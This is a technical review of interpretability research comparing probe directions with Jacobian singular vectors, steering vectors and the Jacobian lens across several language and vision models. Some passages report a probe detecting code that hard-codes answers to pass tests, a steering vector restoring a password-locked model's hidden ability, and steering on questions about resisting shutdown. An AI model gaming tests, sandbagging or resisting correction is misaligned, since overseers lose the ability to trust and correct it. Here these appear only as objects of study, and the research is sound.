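The probe was a truth direction developed by Bürger and colleagues. Tiwari and colleagues regressed the activations at layer 20 on whether each statement was true and whether it was negated, then kept the part associated with truth. A random true statement scored higher along this direction than a random false one 98% of the time. The regression predicts activations from labels, while an ordinary linear probe predicts labels from activations, so the result is closer to a difference of means than to an ordinary probe. In the terms of the worked example, it is a writing direction, whereas the gradient is a reading direction, so some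 mismatch between them would be unsurprising even if Gemma made full use of truth.

Tiwari and colleagues rejected a logistic regression probe because its most important features depended on the penalty for large weights. The probe with the strongest penalty and the probe with no penalty shared only about 4 of their top 30 features, although both were at least 98% accurate on the training data. This instability is a reason to be cautious about interpreting a probe from its weights.

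They compared the probe and the gradient through the 16,384 features of an SAE. If w is the probe direction and dᵢ is the direction of feature i, the feature's two scores are

|wᵀdᵢ| and the mean of |gᵀdᵢ| over all statements.

Like averaging JᵀJ, taking absolute values before averaging keeps features whose effect changes sign between statements. If g were parallel to w for every statement, the two scores would rank the features identically.

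The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.61 expected by chance. The rank correlation across features was 0.10. Tiwari and colleagues call this a weak overlap, which fairly describes the lists, but 12 is about 20 times the number expected by chance.

The rank correlation may also understate how similar the two directions are. If the feature directions were random and the gradient were the same for every statement, a rank correlation of 0.10 between the absolute scores would imply a cosine of about 0.4 between the probe and the gradient, which is a strong match in a space with thousands of dimensions. Neither assumption is realistic, so 0.4 is only a rough guide, and computing the cosine directly would be better.

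### Removing the features

Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted groups of features from the activation and counted how often Gemma's answer flipped between "True" and "False". "Shared" features ranked highly on both lists, while "probe-only" features ranked highly only on the probe's list. Removing shared features flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing equally large groups flipped about 6% of answers for probe-only features and 1% for random features. Gemma still answered "True" or "False" every time.

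Ranking the features on half of the statements and testing them on the other half gave the same order but a smaller gap, with 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

They also compared different ways of choosing 16 features. (The first row of the table comes from a separate test on the same kind of statements.)

| Removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---:|---:|
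| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| 16 features chosen using their activations | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the whole probe direction had the largest effect, so the direction does influence the answer, despite the paper's title. The study shows that a feature's alignment with the probe is a poor guide to how much of that influence comes from the feature.

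The features with the largest gradients did no better than those most aligned with the probe. For small changes, removing feature i changes M by about

−fᵢ(gᵀdᵢ),

where fᵢ is the feature's strength on that statement. The gradient ranking leaves out fᵢ, so it can select features that are nearly always zero. This is the difference between gain and spread again.

It is less clear why the shared features did so much better than either list alone. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that features on both lists are active as well as aligned, though neither ranking measures activity directly. The truth direction is based on how activations differ between true and false statements, so features aligned with it may be more likely to vary in practice.

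### Taking activations into account

Tiwari and colleagues chose the most effective group without using the gradient at all. The probe's score is approximately

wᵀa ≈ Σ fᵢ(wᵀdᵢ),

plus a constant. A feature with an alignment of 0.5 and a strength of 0.1 adds only 0.05 to this score, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and a strength of 10 adds 1. They learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature, penalising the total weight so that a small number of features would reproduce the probe's score across the statements. Only 3 of the top 16 features chosen this way were also among the 16 most aligned with the probe.

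This raised the flip rate from 6.1% to 17.6%, almost as high as when the whole direction was removed. That is probably because these features together supply much of the activation's component along w, so removing them is similar to removing the direction itself, which was already known to affect the answer. For a similar reason, the covariance-weighted cosine from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* takes activations into account when comparing two probes.

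However, at least some of the features most aligned with the probe were strongly active, since removing them took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features. Inactivity therefore can't be the only problem with them. Their effects may partly cancel, because the features are ranked without regard to whether they raise or lower the probe's score.

The features chosen using their activations moved both the probe's score and the model's answers the most. Tiwari and colleagues describe these two effects as inversely related, which holds for the shared features and the probe-aligned ones but not for this group. A shift in the probe's score therefore doesn't show whether the model uses a feature.

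### What a flipped answer can show

Nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False". In one test of 800 statements, removing shared features caused 86 such flips and 4 in the other direction. Gemma had initially answered "True" 710 times, so it had many more "True" answers to flip, but the flip rate was also higher for "True" answers (12%) than for "False" ones (4%).

This pattern doesn't show whether the answer depends on information about truth. Subtracting a feature sets its strength to zero, which may be far from its usual value. If the removed features normally push towards "True" on all statements, removing them would lower M everywhere and flip the answers closest to the boundary, even if the features don't distinguish true statements from false ones. The same objection applies to projecting out the whole probe direction. Replacing each feature's strength with its average would avoid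 this problem. Exchanging strengths between true and false statements, using the method of the birth-year experiment, would be better still.

The flip rate also depends on how close each answer is to the boundary. Removing 16 shared features flipped 24% of answers about Spanish–English translations but none about classes of animals. A small effect on uncertain answers can produce more flips than a large effect on confident ones, so changes in M would be more informative than flips alone.

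Decomposing a probe into SAE features could also miss much of what determines the probe's score, because the probe may depend heavily on the part of the activations that the SAE leaves out. The SAE's reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original activations, but that average does not measure how much of the truth probe's score they preserve.

This happened when Tiwari and colleagues tried the method on a second probe, which detects when code written by Qwen3-8B passes visible tests by hard-coding the answers. The SAE's reconstructions preserved only 26% of the probe's score, and the other 74% lay in the reconstruction error. Removing 50 selected features flipped 33% of the probe's predictions on reconstructed activations but only 2% on the original ones. They rightly treat this as a case where SAE features cannot explain the probe. The result doesn't show whether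 Qwen uses the probe direction, which could be tested by intervening on the original activations.

The main results come from one model, one layer, one SAE and one task. The task is also unusual, because Gemma was told to answer incorrectly but answered "True" to 89% of the 800 statements. The probe might match the gradient better under ordinary instructions, where correct answers depend directly on truth.

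### An influence that probes hardly detect

A model can also depend on an activation from which a probe recovers little. One example is a vision transformer that Huang and Chang fine-tuned to count between one and ten objects, which it did without error on held-out images. The model divides an image into patches and holds an activation for each one. An extra position, the CLS token, collects information from the patches, and the model uses its activation to make the final prediction.

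In one test, researchers took an image with two objects, removed one to make a second image, and copied the remaining object's activation from the first image into the second. The object was at the same position in both images, so copying a purely local description of it would have made no difference. In the middle layers, however, this changed the predicted count from 1 to 2, and copying in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1. The activation at the object's position must therefore contain some information about the rest of the image, although linear probes did not accurately recover the count from it.

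The mismatch was reversed in the final layers, where probes recovered the count from object positions with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations no longer affected the prediction. This is partly because information at the object positions can't reach the CLS token after the last attention step.

Probes recovered the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, yet swapping the token's activation changed the prediction only when the swap was made in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information from the objects to the CLS token in the middle layers, so later additions could override a swapped value. Activations can therefore contain the right answer well before the prediction depends on them.

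Newer work on models that process both images and text has found similar gaps between what a probe can read and what the model uses. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe along a single direction was informative in layers 0 to 15 of Chameleon-7B, but intervening along that direction had its largest and by far its clearest effect at layer 5. In some layers of one part of another model, BAGEL, a probe succeeded but intervening along a single direction had no effect.

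The evidence that a model can use information a probe can't decode is weaker than the evidence that a probe can decode information the model doesn't use. Huang and Chang trained their probes on only 750 images, using activations of length 768, so more data might have improved the probes. The probes also had to distinguish ten counts across many arrangements of objects, whereas each swap compared two closely related images. The activations could differ clearly between those two images without following a linear rule for counts in general.

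The swaps did not transfer an exact count either. Copying one object's activation from a three-object image into a one-object image raised the prediction to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all with one trained model. A researcher could look for the direction responsible by computing the gradient of the score for "2" minus the score for "1" at the object's position, then swapping only the activation's component along that gradient. If this changed the count as reliably as swapping the whole activation, the gradient would be a direction that the model uses and the count probe missed.

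## Steering: Jacobian singular vectors against contrastive vectors

Another way to compare label-free and supervised directions is to steer with each and see which changes behaviour more. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, a 2026 workshop paper, Ayyub and Strand compared the top right singular vectors of a language model's Jacobian with vectors computed from labelled examples. The singular vectors steered more strongly. This is limited evidence about probes, because the supervised vectors were differences of means and because singular vectors help with steering only after someone has picked the right one.

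### Finding singular vectors without the matrix

Let θ be a vector added to the activations at a source layer, and let Δ(θ) be the change it causes in the activations at a later target layer. The layer-to-layer Jacobian J is the derivative of Δ at θ = 0. Ayyub and Strand's method, power steering, uses the top right singular vectors of J as steering vectors. Ramesh and colleagues edited GAN images with the same kind of vector, whereas Golden steered with a whole detached map. Each activation vector in Qwen3-14B has 5,120 entries, so computing J row by row would take 5,120 backward passes for a single target position.

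Power iteration avoids this by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by JᵀJ. If the vector is c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, then m multiplications turn it into

σ₁²ᵐc₁v₁ + σ₂²ᵐc₂v₂ + …,

and the term with the largest gain soon dominates. With gains of 10 and 5, five multiplications increase the first component about a thousandfold relative to the second. With gains of 10 and 9.9, they increase it by only 11%.

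Block power iteration finds the top k vectors together. *Power Steering*, a forum post about the method, gives roughly the following procedure.

1. Choose a prompt, a source layer and a target layer, and draw k random unit vectors at right angles to one another.
2. Run the model on the prompt and keep the record of operations that backpropagation needs.
3. Compute Jv for each vector v. Backpropagation gives Jᵀu for any vector u at the target layer. Since vᵀJᵀu is linear in u, its derivative with respect to u is Jv.
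4. Backpropagate Jv to the source layer to get JᵀJv.
5. Make the k results perpendicular again and scale them to length one. Without this step they would all drift towards v₁. Then return to step 2.
6. After about five rounds, the vectors span roughly the right subspace but may be rotated within it. Put them in the columns of a matrix Q, and use the eigenvectors of the small matrix QᵀJᵀJQ to rotate them into individual singular vectors.

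Ayyub and Strand report a total of roughly 15 forward passes, or five rounds of about three passes each. They apparently count a batch of k vectors as one pass. So few passes make it practical to search a whole model. In the post, finding the top 12 vectors for every pair of layers in Qwen3-8B took about 30 minutes for one prompt on eight A100 GPUs.

The choice of target layer sometimes made little difference. For one prompt, the top vector at layer 14 for target layer 19 had a cosine of 0.96 with the one for target layer 27. But vectors from different source layers pointed in different directions even when they changed behaviour in the same way, so a probe should be compared with singular vectors from its own layer.

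### MELBO and deep causal transcoding

Power steering is a linear version of an earlier method called MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors". Mack introduced it in 2024 in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. In its simplest form, MELBO looks for the vector of a fixed length R that changes the target layer most:

maximise ‖Δ(θ)‖ subject to ‖θ‖ = R.

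When R is small, Δ(θ) is close to Jθ and the solution is R times the top right singular vector of J. For larger R the network's curvature matters, so Mack uses gradient ascent, which can reach a different solution from each random start. The length R must be intermediate, because short vectors do little and very long ones produce gibberish. Random vectors of the same length as the useful ones usually only make the model rephrase its normal answer.

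Mack argues that the model's later computation must use any direction that has an unusually large downstream effect. But a large effect shows only that the model is sensitive to the direction, since real activations may never vary along it. Mack is still willing to include such directions because they may reveal behaviour that appears only on unusual inputs.

Mack initially doubted that a linear version would be enough. He used a sum-of-squares version of the objective and steered with the first few eigenvectors of its matrix of second derivatives. They had no interesting effect at any length, at least for one prompt and a small Qwen model. At θ = 0 that matrix is exactly 2JᵀJ, so its eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of J, which later worked well for Ayyub and Strand in a larger model.

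Mack then extended MELBO to deep causal transcoding, which models Δ itself as a sum of simple terms:

Δ(θ) ≈ Σ αⱼ g(vⱼᵀθ)uⱼ.

Each term takes the component of θ along an input direction vⱼ, applies a function g, and moves the target layer along an output direction uⱼ. If g(x) = x and the directions are perpendicular, the result is the SVD of J. A second version uses g(x) = x² to fit the second derivatives of Δ. A third uses g(x) = eˣ − 1 to fit derivatives of every order, and is close to the original MELBO objective.

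The nonlinear versions address the problem of overlapping directions from the worked example. If a network responds to two directions that aren't perpendicular, J can be written as a sum of two terms in infinitely many ways, and the SVD returns the one with perpendicular vectors. Higher derivatives rule out most of the alternatives, so they can reveal directions that overlap. When Mack tested the vectors on new prompts, the exponential version did best and the exact SVD was the least promising. In a model trained to do mathematics badly unless the prompt contained a password, an exponential vector partly restored the model's ability, raising its accuracy from 3% to 23%.

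### The supervised rival

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) computes a steering vector from pairs of inputs, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, both inputs in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer appended to it. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the method, a researcher records each input's activation at the last token of one layer and averages the differences:

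v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻).

The researcher then adds v, times a chosen step size, at every token position while the model writes.

CAA uses a difference of means and trains no classifier, so comparing a singular vector with it can't show whether the vector matches a probe direction or steers better than one. CAA is still a sensible steering method to compare against, because Sadeghi and Becker found that directions close to the difference of means generally steered better than the best probe directions. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* describes a steering method that trains a probe on each attention head and keeps the heads with the most accurate probes. Comparing singular vectors with that method would test them against probes more directly.

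### The comparison on Qwen3-14B

Ayyub and Strand compared power steering, MELBO and CAA on seven of Anthropic's evaluations for risks from advanced AI. They used two metrics: the difference between the scores of competing answers at the first generated token, and another language model's judgement of longer sampled responses. Power steering and MELBO steered more strongly than CAA on the kind of evaluation a vector came from, and their effects transferred better to other evaluations. Power steering was close to MELBO on the first metric, but MELBO did modestly better on the second.

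The forum post describes a smaller comparison on the same model, using questions about whether the model would accept human correction or resist shutdown.

| Method | Prompts used to find vectors | Source layer | Vectors to choose from |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Power steering | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| Power steering, several prompts | 32 | 7 | 12 |
| MELBO | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| CAA | 150 | 22 | 1 |

Power steering and MELBO again changed the answers more than CAA did, although every method failed to produce the intended answer on many prompts. At large step sizes, power steering and MELBO also made the model fail to choose an answer much more often, usually more when steering in one direction than the other. CAA did not do this at any step size tested.

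Both differences could be partly due to the size of the steering steps relative to the activations. The steps in the post ranged from −25 to 25, and a step of 25 is probably a much larger share of the activation at layer 7 than at layer 22. In Qwen3-8B, MLP outputs have lengths of 5 to 15 in early layers and 100 to 700 in late ones. A fairer test would use the same layer for every method and compare how far each vector shifts the answers at the same rate of unclear responses.

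Neither the post nor Ayyub and Strand's abstract gives a cosine between a singular vector and a CAA vector. The post reports that power steering and MELBO vectors were much more similar than chance would predict, but this is unsurprising because the two methods share an objective. To compare the label-free and supervised directions, a researcher could compute a CAA vector at layer 7 and measure how much of its squared length lies in the span of the top 12 singular vectors, compared with an average of 0.23% for a random vector.

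### Step-by-step arithmetic

The post tested steering on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training. The prompt asked questions such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" after examples that gave only the final answer. The model usually copied that format, and its accuracy was about 6%. Steering with a singular vector of the Jacobian from layer 7 to layer 25 made it work out a and b first and raised its accuracy to 90%. The post then tested this vector, and another from layer 9 to layer 18, on a wider range of problems.

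| Problems | No steering | Layer 9 to 18 | Layer 7 to 25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Similar to the original prompt | 7.5% | 82.5% | 80.0% |
| Two-digit addition | 0.0% | 68.8% | 71.2% |
| Three variables | 6.2% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| Chained operations | 11.2% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Easy word problems | 96.0% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Hard word problems | 79.0% | 54.0% | 68.0% |

The vectors seem to have made the model work through problems in a format where it normally guessed. They didn't teach it arithmetic, since it could already answer direct multiplication questions with 97.5% accuracy. Both vectors reduced accuracy on hard word problems, where the model did well without them. The post suggests that the step size may be the cause, because it was tuned for the variable problems, but it doesn't test other sizes on the word problems.

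Neither useful vector had the largest gain for its pair of layers. On prompts like the original one, the activation's component along the layer 7 to 25 vector was 3.7 times as large as along a random direction. The ratio was 0.3 for the higher-gain vector from the same pair. On word problems without mathematics, the useful vector's ratio was only 0.6, so real activations seem to vary along it with the type of problem. The component along the layer 9 to 18 vector was instead largest on the problems without mathematics, and the post suggests that this vector represents a more general way of answering questions.

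### Labels return at the selection stage

The arithmetic vector came from a search over 378 pairs of layers and was selected as the best by checking generated answers. The SVD itself needed no labels, but choosing the useful vector required knowing which answers were correct.

The same was true of the comparison on Qwen3-14B. The post chose vector 9 for single-prompt power steering, vector 3 for the multi-prompt version and vector 5 for MELBO. It picked them by how much and how steadily each vector shifted the score difference between answers that accepted human control and answers that favoured survival. Choosing vectors this way requires knowing which answer is which, as CAA does.

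The post also made these choices using the evaluation prompts, which gives the label-free methods an advantage over the single CAA vector. If 12 useless vectors had effects that varied around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the largest effect would still be 1.6 on average. Choosing the vectors on a separate set of prompts would remove this bias.

The SVD may not identify vector 9 reliably. According to the post, the singular values are nearly equal after about the first five, so a small change in the prompt could rotate the later vectors substantially. Vector 9 might be more accurately described as one direction that happened to steer well within a sensitive subspace.

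Filtering vectors without labels can shorten the list but can't reliably determine the final choice. In the post's map of all of Qwen3-8B, the filter selected vectors that greatly changed the next-token probabilities. These sometimes changed only the formatting, or produced one nonsensical token followed by an ordinary answer. MELBO vectors need to be selected in a similar way. Mack found that most vectors in one set of 32 only rephrased the model's normal response, and the original post discusses four.

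The strongest directions can also be difficult to name. *an exploration of the j lens*, an informal and unfinished post, looked for the directions in Gemma-4-31B with the largest average effect on the output across many contexts. At layer 30, one end of the strongest direction combined British spelling with emotional, personal writing, and the other end produced business language. The second strongest had academic prose at one end and childish language and words about nightlife at the other. A probe for any one of these properties might overlap with one of these directions without matching it.

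### How much of a CAA vector is sensitive

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured how much of a CAA vector lies along a model's most sensitive directions. They studied four behaviours, including positive sentiment and honest disagreement with misconceptions, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each one they computed the second derivatives of the loss on a target token with respect to the steering vector. The main part of the resulting matrix is proportional to the average of

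Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where J is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the token scores and p is the list of predicted probabilities. This is the matrix that Xu's measure implies for the unembedding, with the whole remaining network in place of W. Its top eigenvectors, which Azizi and colleagues call sharp directions, are the right singular vectors of an average local map whose output is measured by its effect on the predicted probabilities.

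The top 15 sharp directions contained 1–5% of a CAA vector's squared length, compared with about 0.4% for a random vector. The overlap is therefore greater than chance, but most of the CAA vector lies outside these directions.

Even a small overlap with high-gain directions can dominate the output. Suppose 2.6% of a vector's squared length lies along directions with a gain of 10, and the rest has a gain of 1. The 2.6% accounts for about 73% of the squared response. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the overlap was 2.6% in one case, removing it reduced the change in the predicted probabilities during generation by a factor of three to four. Removing this overlap also improved the generated text in all 25 conditions tested. For example, when steering at one layer of Mistral-7B, the positive sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97.

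Azizi and colleagues also claim that steering along sharp directions reverses the intended behaviour, but the evidence for this is weaker. When they steered with only the sharp part of the CAA vector, the unwanted token was more probable than the target on 53–100% of inputs. Random vectors gave 60–86% in most conditions, and 19 of the 36 results for the sharp part were no higher than 86%. The measure as they define it doesn't subtract the model's preference without steering, so a vector with no effect could also appear to reverse the behaviour.

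These results are compatible with Ayyub and Strand's. Azizi and colleagues used whatever combination of sharp directions happened to be in the CAA vector, whereas Ayyub and Strand tried singular vectors separately and kept the ones that worked. A sensitive subspace may contain good steering vectors even if the CAA vector's component in it is harmful.

The subspace of the sharp directions also overlapped with the top 15 principal components, the directions along which activations varied most, about as little as two random subspaces would. In the neutrino model, however, the most sensitive axis overlapped heavily with the first two principal components. A large gain along a direction is therefore especially poor evidence in these language models that ordinary activations vary much along it.

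### Using labels before taking derivatives

Beaglehole and colleagues use labels earlier, by training a predictor and then finding the directions to which it is most sensitive. Their method, the recursive feature machine (RFM), repeats two steps. It first fits a nonlinear predictor f of the concept, using a matrix M to decide how much each direction counts when measuring the distance between activations. It then replaces M with the average gradient outer product,

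M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(aᵢ)∇f(aᵢ)ᵀ,

so that directions with large gradients count more in the next fit. The top eigenvector of the final M is the concept direction, which for a linear predictor would simply be the probe direction.

The nonlinear predictor did not consistently outperform linear probes. The table gives accuracy at detecting hallucinations using the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. For HaluEval-Wild, the task is instead to classify prompts likely to cause hallucinations.

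| Dataset | RFM | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HaluEval, questions and answers | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| HaluEval, general | 82.0% | 78.6% | 71.0% |
| FAVA | 63.9% | 62.6% | 57.8% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2% | 68.6% | 67.9% |

The RFM's advantage is clearest on the general HaluEval data, where Beaglehole and colleagues took directions learned from questions and answers and tested them on a broader task. Its lead over linear regression on the last two datasets is smaller than the reported variation between runs. Beaglehole and colleagues don't report the angle between an RFM direction and a linear probe, so similar accuracy could come from similar or quite different directions.

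An RFM's accuracy, like a linear probe's, shows only that a concept is decodable. The evidence that its directions can influence the model comes from separate steering experiments. Beaglehole and colleagues added the top eigenvectors at every layer and steered the model towards some concepts for which earlier contrastive methods had failed.

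## The Jacobian lens: averaged maps against probes

Singular vectors come without names, and in the steering experiments researchers needed labelled answers to pick out a useful one. The Jacobian lens instead names each direction after a token in the model's vocabulary. It averages Jacobians over ordinary text to find each token's direction in the middle of the network. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also split probe directions into a part that the lens explains and a part that it doesn't, and measured which part changes the model's answers.

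### A direction for each token

Let a(ℓ, t) be the activation at layer ℓ and token position t. The lens for layer ℓ is the matrix

J = average of ∂a(last, t′) / ∂a(ℓ, t).

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. For Sonnet 4.5, they stop one layer before the last because the final layer sometimes added noise. To read an activation a, they compute Ja, where J is the averaged Jacobian, normalise it, multiply by the unembedding matrix and list the highest-scoring tokens.

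An older method, the logit lens, omits J and applies the unembedding matrix directly to the activation. This assumes that middle layers represent words the same way the final layer does, an assumption that was also a problem for Golden's token lists. On a question with the unstated intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but it gave fragments such as "vah" in lower layers.

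If w_q is the unembedding row for token q, the token's lens direction is

Jᵀw_q = Σ σᵢ(uᵢᵀw_q)vᵢ.

Ostrow and colleagues point out that every lens direction is a mixture of the right singular vectors of J. A singular vector gets a large weight if it has a high gain and its output direction resembles the token's unembedding row. DaP uses the same formula for images, but averages over prompts containing one particular question.

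Suppose J has gains of 5 and 1, and the unembedding rows for "France" and "Germany" are (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1) in the coordinates u₁ and u₂. Their lens directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the coordinates v₁ and v₂. Each has a cosine of 0.71 with v₁, but v₁ doesn't distinguish the two countries. A probe that separated them would return v₂, the lower-gain direction, which is also the direction of the difference between the two lens vectors.

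When two singular values of J are equal, their singular vectors are not unique. The lens direction Jᵀw_q is still well defined, because it does not depend on which pair of vectors the software returns.

### How much of an activation the lens explains

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, and in the middle layers the lens directions span most of the residual stream. Almost any probe direction would therefore lie in their span, so measuring its overlap with that span would not distinguish it from other directions. Gurnee and colleagues instead approximate a vector with a weighted combination of a few lens directions. They call the set of all such combinations J-space, usually allowing up to 25 directions and no negative weights.

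They chose 25 because, in the median case, adding more lens directions improved the approximation no more than adding random ones. With 25, the lens directions never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. Most of the variation among activations therefore lies outside J-space, and a probe trained on activations can use all of it.

### Swapping one word for another

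To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues swap them. They put the lens directions for two tokens in the columns of a matrix V, compute the activation's coordinates c = V†a, exchange the two coordinates to get c′, and replace a with

a + V(c′ − c).

The swap leaves everything outside the plane of the two directions unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6, although the prompt names neither animal. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this one, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

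Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers' own directions, to check whether the "spider" swap changed the answer only because the direction for "spider" overlaps with the direction for "8", without affecting any reasoning about animals. Swaps of the unspoken step took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17% of its depth. If overlap explained the result, both kinds of swap should have worked at the same depth.

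The lens also picked out better directions for this purpose than a map fitted to predict the output. That map, the tuned lens, predicts the next token better at every layer but tends to report the final answer where the Jacobian lens shows the unspoken step. Ablating a Jacobian lens direction changed the model's predictions about twice as much on these questions as ablating a logit-lens or tuned-lens direction did. By Stein's lemma, a least-squares fit and an average Jacobian would agree if activations were Gaussian, but Ostrow and colleagues note that real ones have heavy tails and a few enormous values. (The tuned lens also aims only at the next token, while the Jacobian lens counts effects on later ones.)

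### Splitting a probe in two

Gurnee and colleagues then built probes without using the lens. For an unspoken step such as "China", they averaged the activations over prompts that implied China in different ways, then subtracted the average over all steps, including China. They approximated each probe with 25 lens directions, which captured 10–15% of its squared length. They could then swap either this J-space part or the rest of the probe.

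In a similar experiment, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. The concept vectors came from prompts of the form "Tell me about [concept]", and their J-space part made up only 6–7% of their squared length. In the table, a swap succeeds in the two-step task if the new answer becomes the model's top prediction, and in the naming task if the new item reaches the top five.

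| What they swapped | Two-step question | Naming an item |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lens directions | 60% | 88% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% | 59% |
| Rest of the probe | 28% | 5% |
| Rest, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% | 0% |

Most of the probe's length therefore lies along directions that have little effect on these answers. This makes sense because the probe is a difference of means, which can include changes that the later layers don't use, while a lens direction represents what those layers respond to.

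The experiment doesn't show that 90% of an ordinary probe is useless. Gurnee and colleagues tested only differences of means, and a trained classifier might give less weight to the part that the later layers don't use. The part outside J-space may also matter for other outputs.

Two details make the contrast look stronger than it is. In the naming task, Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every change to the same length. The J-space part has 6–7% of the vector's squared length, or about a quarter of its length, so rescaling made it nearly four times as strong relative to the rest as it is in the original vector. The comparison therefore measures each part's effect per unit of length, not its contribution at its original size. Also, holding the J-space coordinates fixed stops the new concept from entering J-space, but it keeps the original concept's signal in place too, which could work against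 the swap.

Some of the 10–15% overlap with the probes could be due to chance. If 100,000 lens directions pointed at random in a 4,096-dimensional space, the best 25 would capture about 9% of any vector's squared length. The success of the swaps is much better evidence that this small part matters than the overlap is.

### Readable but unused, and used but unreadable

A direction can appear in the lens without affecting a particular output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages and replaced the lens direction for the passage's language with another language's, such as "Spanish" with "French". When they asked for the passage's language or for a famous author who wrote in it, the answer almost always matched the new language. When they asked for a continuation, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often for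 the questions and the continuation.

The model can also use information that the lens misses. In 11 passages with lines of roughly equal length, Sonnet 4.5 broke new lines at about the right point, although the lens showed no numbers. Replacing the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties made no difference. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the length of a line, the lens did show numbers, and in one example the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

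Line length strongly affected where the model broke the line, but apparently not through directions that make it output a number. A probe trained on line lengths might find the information because it isn't limited to such directions. The lens needs no labels, but it can miss information that a probe would find, particularly when the concept has no single-token name or the model uses it without being likely to mention it.

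### What averaging keeps

A prompt's Jacobian can differ greatly from the average. Ostrow and colleagues work out which directions survive the averaging. Let K be the Jacobian for one context and one lag, the number of tokens between the position that changes and the position where the effect appears. For a unit direction v, they define three quantities:

- **Response size**, a(v), is the average length of Kv over all contexts and lags.
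- **Consistency across positions**, ρ_pos(v), is the average length of Kv after averaging over lags within each context, divided by a(v).
- **Consistency across contexts**, ρ_con(v), is the length of Kv after averaging over both lags and contexts, divided by its average length after averaging over lags alone.

Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1. When the three are multiplied together, the intermediate terms cancel and leave ‖Jv‖, so the largest gain of the averaged map is

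σ₁ = max over v of a(v) · ρ_pos(v) · ρ_con(v).

This holds for any set of Jacobians. The top singular vector is the direction that achieves this maximum, and each later one achieves the maximum among directions perpendicular to those before it.

A direction can be weak in the averaged map for different reasons. If its effect reverses from one token to the next, ρ_pos is low, so the averaged map favours information such as a document's topic over information such as the next word's part of speech. If its effect reverses between contexts, as in the earlier example about tone, ρ_con is low.

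A direction that matters only in rare contexts can rank low in the averaged map even if its response is perfectly consistent, because its average response is small. Suppose one direction has a response of 50 in one context out of 1,000 and none elsewhere, while another has a response of 1 in every context. Their gains in the averaged map are 0.05 and 1. Averaging JᵀJ instead would give squared gains of 2.5 and 1 and put the rare direction first. The Jacobian lens could therefore miss behaviour that appears only on unusual prompts, while an average of JᵀJ could mislead someone looking for generally useful concepts.

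Ostrow and colleagues propose multiplying each Jacobian by e^(−iωτ), where τ is the lag, before averaging. This is meant to recover directions whose effects alternate between positions. Setting ω = 0 gives the ordinary lens. Other values of ω give more weight to effects that repeat at a particular rate, which might help to isolate syntax.

Averaging can also remove the ranking of directions by gain. Suppose every prompt's map has gains of 10, 1 and 0.1 along the same three axes, but in a random order for each prompt. Each map has a clear top direction, but over many prompts every axis has an average gain of about 3.7, so no direction stands out.

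Ostrow and colleagues compared averaged and individual Jacobians in four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They used 768 Jacobians per model, from 96 texts that included encyclopedia articles, code, poems and recipes. In their plots, the average's leading singular values and singular vectors differ from those of the individual Jacobians. A probe that matches a singular vector of the average therefore may not match one of the Jacobian for a particular prompt.

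### Singular vectors and probes in a small transformer

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers that had to track three hidden variables. In one experiment, the variables differed only in how long they tended to persist, which changes the response size. The leading singular vectors of the averaged map matched the variables in the predicted order. In another experiment, the variables moved at different speeds, which changes consistency across positions. The order was again as predicted in every run at the first layer tested and in all but one run at the second.

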